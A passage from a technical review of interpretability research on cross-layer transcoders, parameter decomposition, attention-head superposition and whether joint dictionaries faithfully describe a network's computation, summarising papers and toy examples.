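Anthropic did not release its CLT training code, so other groups wrote their own. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers. Their CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both scores are higher than in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ.

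The Llama CLT has 65,536 features per layer. Each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million entries, which brings the CLT to about 20 billion weights in total, while the model it describes has little more than one billion. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations filled about 4 terabytes even after compression. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score instead of a low reconstruction error, but the results were unstable and noisy.

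In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used CLTs to study how models handle English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in all five scores 1, and one equally active in just two scores about 0.43.

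In 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell toward the end. The pattern was the same whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data, and also appeared in a model trained without English. It did not appear in the 4-layer models. Harrasse and colleagues found that a small set of features in the last layers largely determines the output language, and that changing these features can replace one language with another.

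These late features get much of their information directly from early features and from the tokens. The simplest explanation is that this information persists across layers. If so, the layers that a long arrow in a CLT graph crosses need not have contributed to the late feature.

CLTs also work on vision models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained them on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* CLIP's vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch like a token, and adds a token that summarizes the whole image. Their CLTs explained about 85–95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the dataset and the version of CLIP. In one version, the first and last layers were the easiest to reconstruct and layers 7 to 9 were among the hardest.

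When the CLT replaced the MLP layers near the end of the network, or replaced every MLP layer but only for the summary token, the model classified images about as well as before, and sometimes better.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features contribute to a later layer's predicted output. The shares add up to 1 but can be negative. If the prediction along some direction is 2, and two layers contribute 3 and −1, their shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The features that read at a layer accounted for most of that layer's output for patches, while contributions for the summary token came from many layers. The team still recovered the original accuracy when they kept only the four highest-scoring layers out of 12.

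The difference between patches and the summary token is informative because two of the three CLT designs in the study had no penalty on decoder length. These designs limited how many features could be active at each layer, but a feature could write to additional layers without being penalized. The result for patches still doesn't rule out shared computation, because the features at each layer could separately describe that layer's share of a joint computation, as per-layer transcoders would.

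### Splitting the weights instead

A CLT substitutes for the MLP layers, so it may work differently from the original weights. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all the weights in a network as one long list of numbers and split it into components, which are lists of the same length that add up to the original. A component can have nonzero numbers in any layer or attention head. If a model stored the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, one component could contain all the weights involved.

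A list of numbers can be split into a sum in endless ways, so the method needs two further requirements. The network should need as few components as possible for any given input, and each component should be simple, meaning low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and a rank-10 matrix is a sum of ten such matrices.

Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), repeats the following steps during training:

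1. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Run the network again with only the most influential components, and adjust these so that the output matches the original.
3. Adjust all the components so that their sum stays close to the original weights, and penalize active components for high rank, added up over all layers.

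A common problem with sparse dictionaries is that they can keep improving their sparsity by adding features. For example, a transcoder can describe a layer that only rotates its input with ever more features, each active on fewer inputs. The components of a parameter decomposition can't multiply in this way because they must add up to the layer's original weights.

### A toy network that spreads functions over two layers

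Braun and colleagues tested APD on a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 functions, *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* + ReLU(*xᵢ*). The task was the same as in their disputed single-layer experiment, but the neurons were split evenly between two MLP layers. The residual stream had 1,000 dimensions and carried each *xᵢ* to the output, so the MLP layers only had to compute ReLU(*xᵢ*).

To find out which neurons compute a function, the team multiplied how strongly each neuron reads input *i* by how strongly it affects output *i*. The neurons with large values for a function were in both layers. Because there are twice as many functions as neurons and each function uses several neurons, many neurons must also help compute more than one function. The network therefore meets both conditions for superposition across layers and, unlike the constructions of 2024, developed this structure through training.

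APD began with 200 components, 100 of which could fall out of use. Most of the remaining components matched a single function and included the right neurons from both layers. More of them covered two functions than in the single-layer test. One reason is that APD used a fixed number of active components for each batch of inputs, which could exceed the number of active inputs.

The experiment may not show layers working purely in parallel, because the network reads output *i* along the same direction in which it stores input *i*. When the first layer writes its share of ReLU(*xᵢ*), it changes what the second layer reads as *xᵢ*, so the second layer may be responding partly to the first layer's output. A component with weights in both layers would look the same whether the layers worked in parallel or in sequence.

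The dispute over the single-layer network also makes it less certain why training produced this arrangement. That uncertainty matters less for testing APD, because the test only requires a network whose functions are spread over layers.

APD itself needed too much memory for real models. Each component is as large as the whole network, so 200 components take 200 times the memory. The method also needed careful tuning. It slightly favors components that stay within one layer, because a function that needs one rank-one matrix in a single layer may need one in each of two layers when spread out, and APD then counts it as less simple.

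### Removing pieces at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces. In Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), a small network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

*g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece (*g* = 1) stays at full strength, while a piece with no importance (*g* = 0) can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. Training requires the output to stay the same despite these random reductions, and penalizes high values of *g*.

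If a decomposition contains two large pieces that cancel each other exactly, removing both changes nothing, so both could be counted as unimportant. SPD prevents this by reducing the pieces independently. When it removes most of one and little of the other, they no longer cancel, and the output changes.

SPD repeated the test with two layers and added a harder one, with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers. APD had worked poorly on more than two layers. In both networks, SPD found a piece for each function in each layer's input matrix, which determines what the neurons receive. But the results depended on the random starting point, and in the two-layer network the pieces tended to be slightly too strong, for reasons the team did not understand.

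SPD does not itself connect the pieces in different layers. The researchers knew which functions the network computed, so they could easily see which pieces belonged together. Nobody has a list of the functions a language model computes, so an automatic method would have to group pieces that tend to be important for the same inputs.

Such a method could group too much. The output matrices of the two-layer toy network split into 50 pieces, all important whichever input was active. The team counted these as a single component spanning both layers, but this grouping shows little more than that the network always uses all of its output weights. Two successive steps of a multi-step circuit would also look like one component if they always occurred together. The pieces would still show which layer each step is in, whereas a CLT feature may have merged the steps.

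Even in a toy network, the right decomposition can be uncertain. In the single-layer network, APD had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had initially considered both possible, but they concluded that SPD was right and that APD's error came from a poorly chosen setting.

SPD also favors functions that stay within one layer, because a function with an important piece in each of two layers has twice the penalty. The penalty can't move a computation to a different layer, since the pieces of each matrix still have to add up to that matrix. A more serious limitation is that SPD estimates each piece's importance only from the activation entering it. The team warned that the estimate might need information from later layers. If a computation is spread thinly over many layers, the estimate could be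 unreliable for the same reason that inspecting a single layer would be.

### How far parameter decomposition has reached

Later in 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with an induction head, and in GPT-2 small they found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". The GPT-2 experiment covered only one layer.

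In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model for the first time, using a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the combination of removals that most damages the output, whereas SPD uses random removals.

Random reductions and adversarial removal can give very different results when small effects cancel. Suppose that 100 pieces count as unimportant, and that removing any one of them shifts an output by 0.01, upward for half of them and downward for the rest. Random reductions typically shift the output by about 0.03 in total. An adversary can remove only the 50 whose removal shifts it upward, for a total shift of 0.5. VPD would then have to treat some of these pieces as important. In a shorter post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model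 Parameters*, the team reports that adversarial removal seemed to matter a good deal for identifying which pieces the output depends on.

In their comparison, VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than either per-layer transcoders or CLTs, and its pieces were about as easy to interpret. VPD also works on attention layers, where a typical piece spans several heads. To test their understanding, the team edited the model's weights by hand and changed how it predicts emotions.

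This is stronger evidence for the method than for shared computation across layers. The 2026 work includes an automatic way to group pieces from different matrices, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it because most pieces made sense without grouping. Nearly all of their analysis therefore concerns pieces that each belong to a single matrix, and the connections between those pieces. A four-layer model also leaves little room for several layers to share one step, since successive steps may take up most of the layers.

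Decomposing deeper models in full would take a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey propose looking only for the components a model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large catch-all component. They used this method to extract the part of a four-block language model that handles CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The same approach could make it practical to check a single suspected case of shared computation in a model with many more layers.

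## 2024 to 2026: attention heads in trained language models

Toy models had shown that attention heads can share operations under suitable conditions. Starting in 2024, researchers looked for this sharing in language models, where nobody knows in advance which operations the heads perform. They found that most heads do several jobs, and that many of these jobs involve more than one head. But in May 2026, Anthropic researchers wrote that they still had no confirmed example of superposition across heads in a real language model.

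### Heads with several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, mostly in GPT-2 small. A head computes a value vector at each position and averages these vectors, giving more weight to the positions it attends to. They joined the averages from all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained an SAE on it, because separate SAEs for each head would have missed features that several heads produce together.

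The long vector has a separate section for each head, and so does each feature's direction. A head's share of a feature is the length of its section of that direction, divided by the sum of all the sections' lengths. For example, if a feature's direction has length 3 in one head's section, 1 in another's and 0 in the rest, the two heads have shares of 75% and 25%.

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the team examined the ten features to which that head contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. One head in layer 10 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". Removing this head affected the loss on both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer.

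Doing several jobs is only one of the two conditions for superposition, and it is weaker evidence of superposition in heads than in neurons. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it has two meanings, other neurons are needed to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions and use different ones for different jobs, so a later layer can distinguish the jobs from that head's output alone.

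Examining ten features per head also can't show how many features need several heads, because it selects features that one head dominates. If all 12 heads in a layer contributed equally to a feature, each would have a share of about 8%, and the feature would probably not be in any head's top ten. Later, He and colleagues cited this study and another, of a model that plays the board game Othello, for finding features that several heads contribute to. Such features could come from redundant heads, since two heads that can each produce the feature alone would also give the SAE one feature with two large sections.

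Attention heads that look redundant may have different functions. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that one of them mostly needs at least two preceding tokens to match. They measured each head's average attention to the token that induction should copy. On random repeated text, the first head's score rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with two or more, while the second head already scored 0.7 with one. They then took real examples with longer matches and changed a token so that only one preceding token still matched. The first head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head still scored 0.43.

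### A search in factual recall

*Summing Up the Facts* began as a search for superposition among heads. A model probably knows many more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it might retrieve them by using heads in combination. The study gives a made-up example with two heads, X and Y, and three kinds of facts, A, B and C. Head X is active when the model needs A or B, and head Y when it needs A or C. Each head always adds the same amounts to the scores of the three answers:

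| Fact needed | Active heads | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The right answer always has the highest score. But head X writes the same thing whether the model is retrieving A or B, so someone who studied only that head couldn't tell which.

The researchers looked for something like this in Pythia-2.8b, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For the scheme to work, the word "country" would have to influence which heads retrieve facts from "Colosseum", but they found too little of this influence.

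Some heads retrieved facts about the subject whatever the question was. One such head still raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads attended to "country" and raised the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. A third group did both, and the MLP layers also raised the scores of countries in general. "Italy" had the highest total because all three groups and the MLP layers raised its score.

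The study compares this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6.

The heads that recall a fact are spread across many layers, and some of them help with several kinds of questions. They are still easier to inspect than the made-up example, because most of their contributions make sense separately. One head supplies facts about the Colosseum and another supplies names of countries, so an investigator could read the contributions one at a time and add them up.

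### Multitoken transcoders

In their 2025 update, Jermyn and colleagues tried to measure how much heads share in an 18-layer language model. They first trained a replacement layer with many simple heads, much as Mathwin and colleagues had done for toy models. Some of the new heads performed a single skip-trigram and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and they found the training hard to improve.

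They then developed the multitoken transcoder, which reuses the attention patterns of the original heads. It works in three steps:

1. At each position *s*, an encoder computes the strength *f*ᵢ(*s*) of every feature *i*, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature has a head loading vector, which contains one weight *c*ᵢₕ for every head *h* in the layer. The transcoder uses these weights to combine the heads' attention patterns *A*ₕ into a pattern for that feature. This pattern moves the feature's strength from earlier positions to the current position *t*: *g*ᵢ(*t*) = Σₛ Σₕ *c*ᵢₕ *A*ₕ(*t*, *s*) *f*ᵢ(*s*).
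3. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by *g*ᵢ(*t*) and adds up the results to predict the layer's output.

One extra weight lets a feature stay at its own position. The weights can be negative, as in the toy model that fitted five operations into two heads.

The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features. One feature attended to anything that broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had almost identical head loading vectors. When the team grouped features by these vectors, some groups had a recognizable purpose, such as induction in computer code.

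Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features needed several heads by training another version that used only one head per feature. It usually needed two to four times the L0 to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They considered these results moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The comparison shows that assigning each feature to one head describes these layers poorly. If restricting the transcoder only split each feature into one copy per head, the result would mean features typically use two to four heads, but it wouldn't show why.

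One possible reason is that some heads are partly redundant. If two heads copy the same information with somewhat different attention patterns, one feature can combine those patterns, while the restricted version may need a feature for each. If the patterns were identical, one head's pattern would be enough.

Heads could also mix their jobs even when there are enough heads to keep them separate. Suppose a layer has two heads and two operations, whose attention patterns are *P*₁ and *P*₂. Each head could perform one operation. But the heads could also have the patterns

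*A*₁ = ¾*P*₁ + ¼*P*₂ and *A*₂ = ¼*P*₁ + ¾*P*₂.

The original patterns can then be recovered exactly, because 1.5*A*₁ − 0.5*A*₂ = *P*₁ and 1.5*A*₂ − 0.5*A*₁ = *P*₂. The full transcoder needs two features, one for each operation, while the restricted version needs four. Both operations use both heads, but the layer has no more operations than heads. The comparison can't distinguish this layer from one that has more operations than heads. Inspecting one head at a time is equally misleading in both cases.

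### Thousands of smaller heads

A multitoken transcoder can only combine attention patterns that the model's heads already have. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), developed by He and colleagues, removes this restriction. It uses thousands of small heads to imitate an attention layer, and each head writes in a single direction. A layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads, and its Lorsa replacement has about 6,000, of which only the 64 most active contribute at each token. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, and its replacement has about 32,000, of which 128 contribute at each token.

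The small heads still need large QK circuits. Performance dropped significantly when these circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. To limit the number of weights, groups of small heads share a QK circuit, so the 6,000 heads in a Pythia layer have only 96 different circuits. Each group is much like an ordinary head whose output must be sparse. In one test, Lorsa left about 11.3% of the variance unexplained when it learned its own QK circuits and 12.4% when it used the original heads' circuits, so learning where to attend helped slightly.

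To find out where the small heads came from, the team traced those for Pythia-160M back to the original heads. They counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each small one:

- about half came mainly from one original head
- about a quarter came from two
- about an eighth came from three
- about an eighth came from more than three

By this count, about half of the small heads combine several original heads, although the main text of the same paper gives a figure of about a quarter. The count depends on the threshold, since a small head that is 85% from one original head and 15% from another counts as coming from two.

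A bigger problem is that Lorsa counts output directions rather than operations. An induction head can copy many words, and Lorsa divides this behavior among many small heads, such as one for "you" and another for last names. If two original heads both perform induction, each small head may count as coming from both, even if the original heads are redundant. The small head for "you" comes almost equally from two induction heads in layer 5. Luger and colleagues note that attention-output SAEs and multitoken transcoders split such behaviors in the same way.

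Separating a layer into small heads can still leave one task split across several of them, even when an investigator can describe what each head responds to. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three small heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so an investigator needs all three heads to identify the number.

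### Small models with known tasks

Researchers can check claims about shared heads more directly in small trained models, because they know what the heads have to compute. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* shows what one shared head does in models that predict an output for a new input by comparing it with earlier examples. These models normally use heads in pairs. The positive head gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new one and adds their outputs, while the negative head gives more weight to examples with opposite inputs and subtracts their outputs.

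In a model with three heads for two tasks, one head acted as the positive head for one task and the negative head for the other. The model still effectively made a separate prediction for each task, as it would with four heads. The arrangement varied between training runs.

The evidence in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* is less direct. The model had to match 12,800 kinds of handwritten characters with their labels, and the second of its two layers had only eight heads of eight dimensions each. On average, the heads all seemed to do the same thing, but their attention could be quite different on individual sequences.

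The researchers then made a head concentrate its attention more strongly on its preferred token. This improved performance when that head was the only active one in the layer, but often worsened it when all eight were active. If the heads were independent copies of each other, improving one should not hurt performance. The result suggests that each head's attention depends on what the others contribute, but it doesn't show which characters each head handles.

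*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) shows that single attention heads can be unreadable even when the whole computation is known exactly. The researchers trained transformers on sequences that depend on several independent hidden factors, and could calculate how a model should update its prediction for each factor. The heads did not separate the factors, even though the models kept them at right angles in the residual stream.

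The task determines only the total of what the heads write about each factor, so each head's contribution can vary as long as the total stays the same, as in the example with *A*₁ and *A*₂. A head could handle one factor, share a factor with other heads, or contribute to several factors. The arrangement that training produced depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

Some heads looked uninterpretable alone, even though the heads together carried out the predicted computation precisely. The researchers recovered this computation by combining each head's attention pattern with what its OV circuit writes about a given factor. They could do this because the factors were separate and known in advance. In a language model, an investigator would have to find the factors first.

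### Sharing between attention layers

Multitoken transcoders and Lorsa each analyze one layer at a time. As He and colleagues acknowledge, Lorsa can't find operations that several layers perform together. They suggest that a version covering several layers might be feasible.

Jermyn and colleagues ran a first test of this kind with what they call attention value SAEs. They chose layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, one on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets joined. At the same error, the joint SAE had about half as many active features as the other two combined. The team considered this significant evidence for attention representations that span layers.

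As with the crosscoder, persistence could explain this result. A head computes its value vectors from the residual stream, so a feature that layer 3 writes can appear in the value vectors of both layer 4 and layer 10. If the same features are active in both layers, a joint SAE needs half as many active features as two separate SAEs combined. The experiment therefore suggests that heads in the two layers read many of the same features, but not that they compute anything jointly. If a joint SAE also halved the L0 for two layers whose heads have unrelated functions, shared induction could not be the reason.

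The way the team combined the errors may also have favored the joint SAE. They added the errors of the two separate SAEs and divided the sum by √2. If each SAE misses half of the variance in its layer, this gives a combined error of 0.71 instead of the average, 0.5.

The team also trained SAEs on attention outputs from several layers at once, for use in attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. These SAEs gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than separate SAEs for each layer, and made the graphs somewhat simpler. Training on outputs rules out simple persistence, as it does for MLP layers, but it doesn't rule out amplification or the possibility that heads in each layer copy the same information independently.

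A later experiment suggests that heads in different layers can also replace one another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". To prevent the model from predicting "Sally", they had to change the input to about 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

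According to the team, when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it. This is a form of redundancy in which the backup becomes active only when the first head fails. It complicates the deletion test for distinguishing joint computation from amplification. If deleting one layer's contribution makes a later layer respond, the final strength of a feature no longer shows what each layer was doing before the deletion.

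### Why heads attend where they do

Attention-output SAEs and multitoken transcoders can show what a head moves, but not why it attends to one token rather than another. Kamath and colleagues addressed this with QK attribution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two positions depends on the residual stream at both of them. Suppose an SAE describes the stream at the current position as Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**v**ᵢ and the stream at the earlier position as Σⱼ *g*ⱼ**v**ⱼ, where *f* and *g* are feature strengths and **v** are feature directions. If *W* is the matrix that represents the head's QK circuit, the score is

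Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ*g*ⱼ (**v**ᵢᵀ*W***v**ⱼ),

plus terms for the SAE's errors and constants. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at each position, and the largest terms show why the score is high. They don't fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax makes positions compete. A head may attend to a token only because every other token has a lower score.

The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each arrow in an attribution graph. This is difficult with a cross-layer transcoder, whose arrows can pass through several heads in a row. In a model with 12 heads per layer, an arrow that crosses five layers can take 13⁵, or about 370,000, routes, since it can go through any head in a layer or skip the layer. The team avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each arrow then covers only one layer, and its value is the sum of the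 contributions from that layer's heads, its MLP and the direct path.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "yes" or "no" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One set of heads, which the researchers called concordance heads, attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched. Another set, called discordance heads, did so when they didn't. When the researchers changed the heads' input from "yellow" to "red", the model's answer switched from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out a banana's color first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

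The same heads seemed to check statements such as "18+5=23". Scaling up the output of a single concordance or discordance head could reverse the answer, and scaling up several had a stronger effect. The team suggests that different concordance heads might check different aspects of a statement. If so, the model divides the check among several heads that it also uses for other checks, but an investigator can still understand what each head contributes.

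### Heads with one clear job

Induction heads are the strongest counterexamples to widespread sharing. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to induction. One head in layer 5 scored 4.0, and the next-highest score was 0.89. The team asks why models perform some operations, like this one, mostly in one head but spread others over several.

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One induction head they found works with rhymes. When a line of a poem ends in "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. Its QK circuit matches sounds instead of words, but its OV circuit copies just as an ordinary induction head's does.

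Another head had seemed to specialize in choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained one. It appears to have a more general function, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, then copying it. The researchers' best guess is that this is the head's only function, although they had checked only a handful of examples.

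The clearest example of a head with several functions was one that earlier work had linked to measuring line length. It also connects pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". These three functions formed separate clusters in the head's activations. The researchers at first missed that its attention between year tokens is strong only for the years 1000 to 1986, which they discovered by trying different years in the same prompt. They did not determine whether this head was in superposition with others.

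A head can also look unreadable because it uses the result of an earlier step. For example, one head mostly attends between places that don't belong together. A test of this head used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a country when one of them was not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's behavior was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a phrase about laughing. The rest of the passage was about a trip to Zambia, and a head in an earlier layer had written features related to Zambia at the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the head's attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. This is a multi-step circuit, and although the words don't show the connection, an investigator can find the intermediate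 result in the residual stream.

These case studies can't show how common any of these patterns are, because they cover only four heads, some of which the researchers chose because they looked promising. Luger and colleagues suspect that some operations are spread over several heads, but they want an example of a behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear from a few heads together. The heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide where to break a line don't qualify, because each makes sense alone. By the same standard, concordance heads probably don't qualify either.

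This is more cautious than the 2025 update, in which Jermyn and colleagues said they had become more confident that models have attention superposition across both heads and layers. Jermyn worked on both papers. The earlier conclusion came from comparing how well different dictionaries fit, whereas the later paper requires a specific operation that someone can trace through the heads. It also raises the question of whether any toy model so far, including Anthropic's own, captures something that happens in real heads.

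Luger and colleagues would also like to find examples in which many heads each have an understandable job when strongly active, but their weak activity together contains a feature that none of them shows clearly. An investigator who looked only at the texts that activate each head most strongly would miss that feature.

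## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether joint dictionaries report the real computation

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) describe many layers with one list of features, and researchers mostly judge them by accuracy and sparsity. Neither measure shows whether a dictionary is faithful, meaning that its steps match the network's. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a CLT can reproduce all of a network's outputs and still leave out a step. They also found that crosscoder features that seem to span many layers often depend on only one or two of them.

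### Unfaithful transcoders for a single layer

A transcoder can be unfaithful even when it covers only one layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Such a layer needs two neurons per number, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons.

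Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature for that input alone. This made its description sparser, since one active feature could replace three, but the layer does not treat that input specially.

As a simplified example, suppose the new feature has strength ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes that amount to all three outputs. On the repeated input its strength is 1, so every output is correct. But if *x*₁ rises to 1.1, all three outputs rise to 1.1, although only the first should.

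Olah tried to prevent this by adding a penalty to the training loss for differences in how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In this toy problem, the penalty removed the memorized feature. Olah does not think a perfect match would be desirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer will respond slightly to those other features, and a good transcoder should ignore these responses.

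A per-layer transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the model's, because each transcoder has to predict the model's true state after a single step. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. If two of them had the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. The limit is weaker for a CLT, because a feature that reads at the first layer can help predict the tenth layer's output without reading anything the model computed in between.

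### A two-step circuit turned into a lookup table

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) showed that a joint dictionary can misreport a network's computation. They built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), which is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

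The first MLP layer has four neurons:

- *e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)
- *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)
- *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)
- *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The four neurons add up to 2 when both XORs are true and to 1 or 0 otherwise, so *i* is 1 only when the whole expression is true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the network has no superposition of any kind.

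The team trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT used only eight features, all in the first layer, which worked as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the results of both layers at once. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

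A single threshold is enough to recognize one of these inputs. The sum *a* − *b* + *c* − *d* is 4 when *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, and at most 2 for the other 15 inputs, so a feature with a threshold of 3 is active only for that input. No single feature of this kind could be active for all four true cases and none of the false ones, for the same reason that no feature could recognize a sum directly from two digits. The CLT instead used a separate feature for each case.

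The per-layer transcoders kept both steps. The second-layer encoder read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and its features were active only when the expression was true. It could have used a lookup table too, because the residual stream still contains the four original inputs at that point.

In the CLT, the second layer's output doesn't depend on the first layer's. The CLT's features write to both layers, as they would if the layers computed the answer together in cross-layer superposition. In the model itself, the second layer can't compute anything without *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*.

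One commenter on the study asked for inputs on which the CLT would give the wrong answer, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table above fails on some of these. If *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the real network gives *e* = 2 and *i* = 1, but the table gives *i* = 0 because none of its four sums exceeds 3.

The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that such inputs would be a useful test, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no one could tell them apart from their answers alone. Another commenter thought a one-step CLT could be faithful here, since one MLP layer can compute the whole expression. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps,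 and that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

A CLT's sparsity penalty mainly discourages features from being active. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. For a feature with strength 1 that writes one unit to each of nine layers, the joined decoder vector has length √9 = 3, whereas the nine separate lengths add up to 9.

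The tanh in the penalty further reduces the added penalty for writing to extra layers. If the constant inside the tanh is 1, writing to nine layers instead of one raises the penalty only from about 0.76 to 0.995, while a second feature in a later layer would add another 0.76. CLTs that keep a fixed number of active features often have no penalty on decoder length.

In the toy network, a faithful description of a true case needs at least two active features, one in each layer, while the lookup table needs only one.

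Lookup tables grow much faster than the networks they replace. With *n* XORs joined by AND, the two-step network needs 2*n* + 1 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true case needs 2ⁿ features. For two XORs, the network needs five neurons and the table needs four features, so the toy network is an unusually easy case for a shortcut. For ten XORs the numbers are 21 and 1,024, and for twenty they are 41 and more than a million. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for more realistic computations, which would force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. However, a CLT with millions of features can still hold many small tables.

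They thought the most promising remedy was to add up the decoder lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers would be penalized about nine times as much as writing to one, but they had not tried it. One commenter, Hansen, had tried this penalty while training CLTs for the open Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were distributed over layers. The penalty also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

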